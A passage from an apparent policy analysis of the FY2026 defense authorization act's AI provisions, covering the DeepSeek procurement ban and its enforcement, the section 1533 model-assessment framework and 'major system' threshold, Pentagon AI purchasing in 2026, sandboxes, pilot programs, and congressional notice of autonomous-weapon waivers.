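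There is less public evidence of military ties. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted American chips. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment and did not describe the official's evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have also accused DeepSeek of trying to extract capabilities from their models. Such extraction would be a reason to protect American companies' technology, but it would not by itself make DeepSeek's models dangerous to use.

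### Comparison with the Huawei ban

The DeepSeek ban follows the approach of the fiscal year 2019 act, which targeted equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The earlier law was stricter in one respect, because it barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that used the equipment as an important part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. Section 1532 does not cover contractors' unrelated work. But the 2019 act gave contractors one year to prepare for its ban on selling the equipment to the government and two years for its ban on using it, while section 1532 allowed only 30 days.

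The telecommunications rules also have a procedure that section 1532 lacks. Under the Department of Defense memo, a company bidding for a contract must state whether it will supply banned equipment or services, which makes it check. If it says it will, officials cannot award the contract without a waiver. If it says it will not, officials can rely on the answer unless they have reason to doubt it, so the process depends heavily on companies' honesty.

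Compliance is harder to check for AI than for equipment. A Huawei router is a physical object with its maker's name on it, but anyone can copy a DeepSeek model, rename it and build it into another product. A software vendor can also switch the model behind a tool without its customers noticing. The civilian ban extends to third-party services developed using DeepSeek. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) identifies tracking these services as a major problem. The bill of materials proposed for fiscal year 2027 would help by listing each model's origin.

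Another objection is that bans on named companies go out of date quickly. Philip Luck, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the Entity List to "whack-a-mole" in the Reuters report because officials must keep adding new targets. Section 1532 has the same problem. Johnson points out that models from Moonshot and Alibaba have also worried national security officials, yet the civilian order names only DeepSeek. The Secretary's power to issue guidance on other companies partly addresses this objection, because the department can respond without waiting for a new law, but only if the Secretary uses that power.

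### Has the department carried out the ban?

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have made public a removal order, guidance on other foreign AI, or a contract clause on DeepSeek. Section 1532 does not require the Secretary to publish an order or guidance. The July 2026 contracting memo does not include section 1532 in its opening list of the measures it implements.

An unpublished order is quite possible, since the civilian ban stayed unpublished for months. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to June 26, and TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July, but the government did not make it public until October. That order does not bind the Defense Department. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the department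 has its own power to issue such orders under the same 2018 law.

The timetable may also have discouraged early guidance on other companies. The section 1512 report, which had to cover models from foreign countries of concern, was due more than seven months after the Secretary's deadline to consider the guidance.

The DeepSeek ban applies to contractors directly, even without a public clause, but the lack of one could make the ban harder to enforce. Without the certification that Freshfields expects, the government would find it harder to bring a False Claims Act case against a contractor that used DeepSeek.

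## How must AI be tested, tried out and taught?

Section 1533 of the act requires the Defense Department to write a common standard for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems against it by January 1, 2028. The department may keep buying and deploying AI before the standard is due. Other sections encourage staff to use AI through isolated test environments, trials and training. Under two more, Congress receives information about autonomous weapons and Cyber Command's spending on AI.

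### The assessment team and its standard

A cross-functional team, a temporary group from many parts of the department, must write the standard. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads the department's AI work, heads the team. Its members represent the officials in charge of AI, information technology, research and purchasing, including those in the military departments and combatant commands. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions, is not on the list, but the Secretary can add other offices.

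The team has six duties:

- develop a standardized framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses;
- write department-wide guidelines for evaluating models it is considering;
- create governance structures for developing, assessing, testing and deploying models;
- decide how thorough an assessment should be, according to the risk of the model's final use;
- help different parts of the department to work together on these tasks;
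- set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI, both military and non-military.

A language model's risk depends on how it is used. An error rate that is tolerable when the model summarizes travel rules could be disastrous when the same model helps plan an air strike.

The framework must set performance standards, testing procedures and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. It must also cover assessment methods, the periods for validating models, and security rules, including those of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which approves cloud services for government use. Models must comply with "ethical principles", which the section does not list but the Congressional Research Service reads as the department's own principles for AI. If so, the department could change this part of the standard by rewriting its principles.

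The framework must let the department reuse assessments by other federal agencies. For example, the team might accept some of the security tests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran on DeepSeek and American models. This would save work, but a civilian test is unlikely to show how a model performs on classified data or in combat.

Congress set no score that a model must reach, and the section does not require the department to withdraw a system that does badly.

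The Secretary must also designate organizations within the department as "functional leads" for particular applications of AI, considering their expertise and their ability to set assessment standards. The Secretary could, for example, choose a medical command to lead on diagnostic tools. The CDAO is the lead for business systems and must issue department-wide guidance on commercial models.

The Secretary has to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of four steps.

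| Deadline | Step | Briefing due if the step is finished on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Establish the team | July 1, 2026 |
| January 1, 2027 | Designate the functional leads | January 31, 2027 |
| June 1, 2027 | Complete the framework and governance structure | July 1, 2027 |
| January 1, 2028 | Complete the assessment of major systems | January 31, 2028 |

The 30 days start when the department completes a step, so if it finishes the framework late, the briefing on it can be late too. Each briefing must cover the department's progress in carrying out the section but need not include results for individual systems, so members of Congress may have to ask for them.

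The team ends on December 31, 2030. Six months earlier, the Secretary must choose a part of the department to take over the team's duties, and Congress will receive yearly reports on that successor for three years.

### Which systems count as major?

The duty to assess systems by 2028 covers only a "major artificial intelligence system", which must pass three tests:

- it is part of, or materially affects, an information system that is classed as high-impact or whose compromise would have a "serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or people;
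- at least 500 people in the department use it each year;
- it supports military operations, training or planning, or other functions of the department, such as human resources.

A system used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation is exempt until the department deploys it for operational use.

A chatbot used across the department would almost certainly qualify. One example is GenAI.mil, which the department planned to release to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Such a chatbot easily has 500 users, and routine office work counts as a function of the department. A chatbot that handled only public information might fail the impact test, but if staff put internal documents into it, a breach could expose enough sensitive material to do serious harm.

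A targeting aid used by 40 analysts would not qualify because it has too few users. It meets the other two tests, since it supports military operations and tampering with it could kill people. The department would have no duty under section 1533 to assess it by 2028, but the team's guidelines and its process for approving uses could still apply.

The number of users could be disputed, because the section does not define "user" or the boundaries of a system. If 600 officers acted on the tool's output without opening it, the department would have to decide whether they were users. If 12 commands each gave the tool to 50 analysts, the department could treat this as one system with 600 users, which it would have to assess, or as 12 small systems that it could leave out.

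### Criticism of the threshold and the timetable

Basumallik and colleagues argue that the systems below the threshold and those still in research may include the department's most advanced AI, where the stakes are highest and monitoring is hardest. They accept that Congress had to limit the duty to keep it manageable, but point out that the department might give its most powerful systems to only a few people. They want Congress to ask how the department will assess these systems and perhaps to require standards for them in a later law.

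They also criticize the timetable. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, while the framework is due almost 18 months after the act became law and the assessments seven months later. A system could pass its assessment in late 2027 and run on a different model by the following spring. The section has no rule on whether a change of model requires a new assessment, though the team could deal with this when it sets the validation periods.

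Basumallik and colleagues defend Congress's approach, noting that technical standards written into a statute could soon go out of date and would be hard to change. They add that Congress sometimes gives agencies unrealistically short deadlines. Even so, they think lawmakers should have given more guidance on vague terms such as "governance structures" and "ultimate use case-based risk".

Standards can become outdated, which is a good reason to let the team decide how accurate a model must be. It is a weaker reason for the 500-user threshold, which is itself a fixed number in a statute. Congress told the team to match the depth of an assessment to the risk of the use, and it could also have used risk to decide which systems need an assessment. That rule would have covered the targeting aid, but it would have led to more argument about what counts as high risk.

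### How the department bought AI in 2026

The department made important decisions about commercial models well before the framework was due. In early 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over contract terms that restricted military use of Claude models, particularly for surveillance and warfare. In May it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent reports. Section 1533 gives the department its own process for approving uses of AI, but does not specify which uses it should refuse.

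The June presidential memorandum on quickly adopting new models gave the department until October 3 to revise its purchasing procedures. That deadline falls about eight months before the framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether the department would coordinate the revision with the team's guidelines for evaluating future models.

On October 20 the department issued guidance on buying large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, as President Trump had ordered in 2025. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes templates that list the evidence of compliance vendors should provide and that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Purchasing officials therefore have instructions on ideological neutrality before the department's broader standard for performance and security is due.

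A Senate bill proposed in October by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would cover contractors with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days. The threshold is based on contract value, not the number of users, so the bill could apply to the company behind a tool that only 40 analysts use.

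### Adoption and training

The act's measures on adoption are mostly small, and two of them impose no firm duty.

| Section | Measure | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | AI research institutes | None; optional |
| 347 | Commercial AI in two logistics exercises | First briefing by March 1, 2026; exercises by September 30, 2026 |
| 350 | Pilots in vehicle maintenance | Start by March 18, 2026; reports by December 18, 2026 |
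| 547 | Navy training pilot | Start by March 18, 2026; ends after one year |
| 1007 | Encouragement to use AI in financial audits | None |
| 1515 | AI content in cybersecurity training | December 18, 2026 |
| 1534 | Task force on AI sandboxes | Set up by April 1, 2026; briefing by August 1, 2026 |

An AI sandbox is an isolated computing environment where staff can try out AI without affecting operational systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) requires the Secretary to establish a task force, chaired by the CDAO, to "identify, coordinate, and advance" the department's work on sandboxes. This is more modest than the House Armed Services Committee's fact sheet, which says that the act "establishes" sandboxes to accelerate experimentation, training and development.

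The task force must find out what users across the department need, list the sandboxes and documentation that already exist, and publish an analysis for users that matches those needs to the existing resources. It must also use department-wide licenses to save money and, where possible, simplify the "authority to operate", a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. Otherwise, each command might build its own sandbox and seek separate approval for much the same software. The task force ends on January 1, 2030.

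The sandboxes must suit both experts and people with little technical skill. Basumallik and colleagues praise this requirement because most sandbox programs concentrate on developers, and ordinary staff also need a safe place to make mistakes. They are concerned that the section does not directly address how a tool should move from a sandbox into real operations after a successful experiment, and they suggest that the task force plan for this.

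A sandbox would probably not count as a major system under section 1533, even with thousands of users, because its isolation should keep it from affecting an important information system. But if the department connected a sandbox tool to such a system, the tool could become subject to assessment.

Section 1515 gives the department's Chief Information Officer until December 18, 2026, to add the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of AI to the cybersecurity training that all service members and civilian employees must take. The AGORA text lists no topics, so a single slide on AI might meet the requirement. A more useful course would cover prompt injection and the unauthorized use of public chatbots. The section does not mention contractors' employees, although the contractor framework under section 1513 must cover training.

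### Trials in logistics, maintenance and Navy training

Section 347 required the department to use commercial AI for logistics in two military exercises during fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 347* (2025), the Secretary and the commanders in charge had to choose one product for each exercise and give small or nontraditional software firms priority consideration. The vendor had to be able to change its software quickly during the exercise. The Secretary also had to speed up approvals for vendors to use the department's data securely.

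Within 30 days of each exercise, the commander must brief Congress on how the AI affected readiness and operational success and recommend further uses. This requirement suggests a reason for the section, which the text does not state. If both exercises took place on time, the last briefing was due by October 30. ARI listed the section among its five policy wins in the act, as an example of purposeful use of AI.

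The department had to name its measures of success in the March briefing, which makes it harder to choose flattering ones after an exercise. But the section does not require a comparison with a similar exercise without AI. Without one, it may be hard to tell whether a unit moved its supplies faster because of the software or because the vendor's engineers were there to help.

Section 350 requires the Army, Navy and Air Force each to run a pilot that uses commercial AI to improve the maintenance of ground vehicles. For example, a system that predicts breakdowns could let mechanics replace a part before it fails. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 350 ("Pilot program for data-enabled ground vehicle maintenance")*, each pilot must assess whether the technology works and how much money it saves, and must identify and reduce risks, including cybersecurity risks. The pilots are authorized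 until January 1, 2029. If they started on the March deadline, the reports due this December will cover at most nine months of work.

The section seems to leave out the Marine Corps, which has many ground vehicles. It defines a covered force as "the Army, Navy, or Air Force", and federal law generally treats the Marine Corps as a separate armed force, though it is part of the Department of the Navy. The 2025 summary of the House Armed Services Committee's draft described pilots for vehicles "in each military service's inventory". The Secretary of the Navy could still include the Marines.

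The Navy's training pilot under section 547 has the best design of the three for finding out whether AI helps. It combines generative AI with spatial computing, which places digital images in a user's surroundings, usually through a headset. A trainee could practice repairing a virtual engine while the software generated new faults and assessed the repairs. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 547* requires the Navy to develop material for at least five occupational specialties and compare the method with other kinds of training, particularly on cost and the time needed to reach training goals.

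If the Navy started the pilot on the March deadline, its final report would be due in June 2027. One year may be enough to measure how fast people learn, but it is a short time to test whether they retain their skills.

### Financial audits and research institutes

Under Section 1007, the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force "shall encourage" the use of AI to make audits of the department's financial statements easier. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1007*, sets no deadline or target and requires no report. The head of the CDAO's office must oversee the adoption of AI in financial management, in coordination with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the department's Inspector General. The previous year's act gave the same officials this task (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1007*), so the new section adds little.

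Section 224 allows the Secretary to establish one or more National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes at universities that do research for the department or at senior military colleges. The institutes would work on basic AI science or on problems that affect many parts of national security, help turn research into products, and train people for AI work. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025) allows five-year awards, renewable once, after a merit-based competition. Every recipient must be based in the United States.

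The institutes could support the assessment work under section 1533, since they are allowed to use the money to build facilities where users can evaluate AI systems before deployment. But the Secretary could decide never to create an institute. Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, seems to have wanted to prevent that. *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a House Armed Services Committee list of amendments to the next defense bill, includes his request for a report on the department's plan to establish an institute.

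### Autonomous weapons and Cyber Command

Section 1061 concerns Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

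The Secretary must now notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports on lethal autonomous weapons that Congress required in the previous year's act.

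The notice gives Congress no power to block a waiver, and the military could use the weapon before the committees hear of it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department also need not send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They recommend requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

The June presidential memorandum also told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The department would still have to report waivers under a new version, because section 1061 applies to "any successor directive". The fiscal year 2024 act also requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the policy.

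Section 1542 adds AI to the yearly assessments of how Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, handles its responsibility for certain budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service, these assessments must now review the command's AI investments and compare them with the milestones in the department's plan for adopting AI in cyber operations. This could show Congress whether spending is following the plan, but not necessarily whether the tools work.

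### Compliance so far

By early December 2026, the deadlines had passed for setting up the assessment team and the sandbox task force, starting the pilots and holding the logistics exercises. The revised cybersecurity training and the reports on vehicle maintenance were due within two weeks. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed the deadlines for the team and the task force but did not say whether the department had met them. As with the security documents, the department can report most of this to Congress without publishing it.
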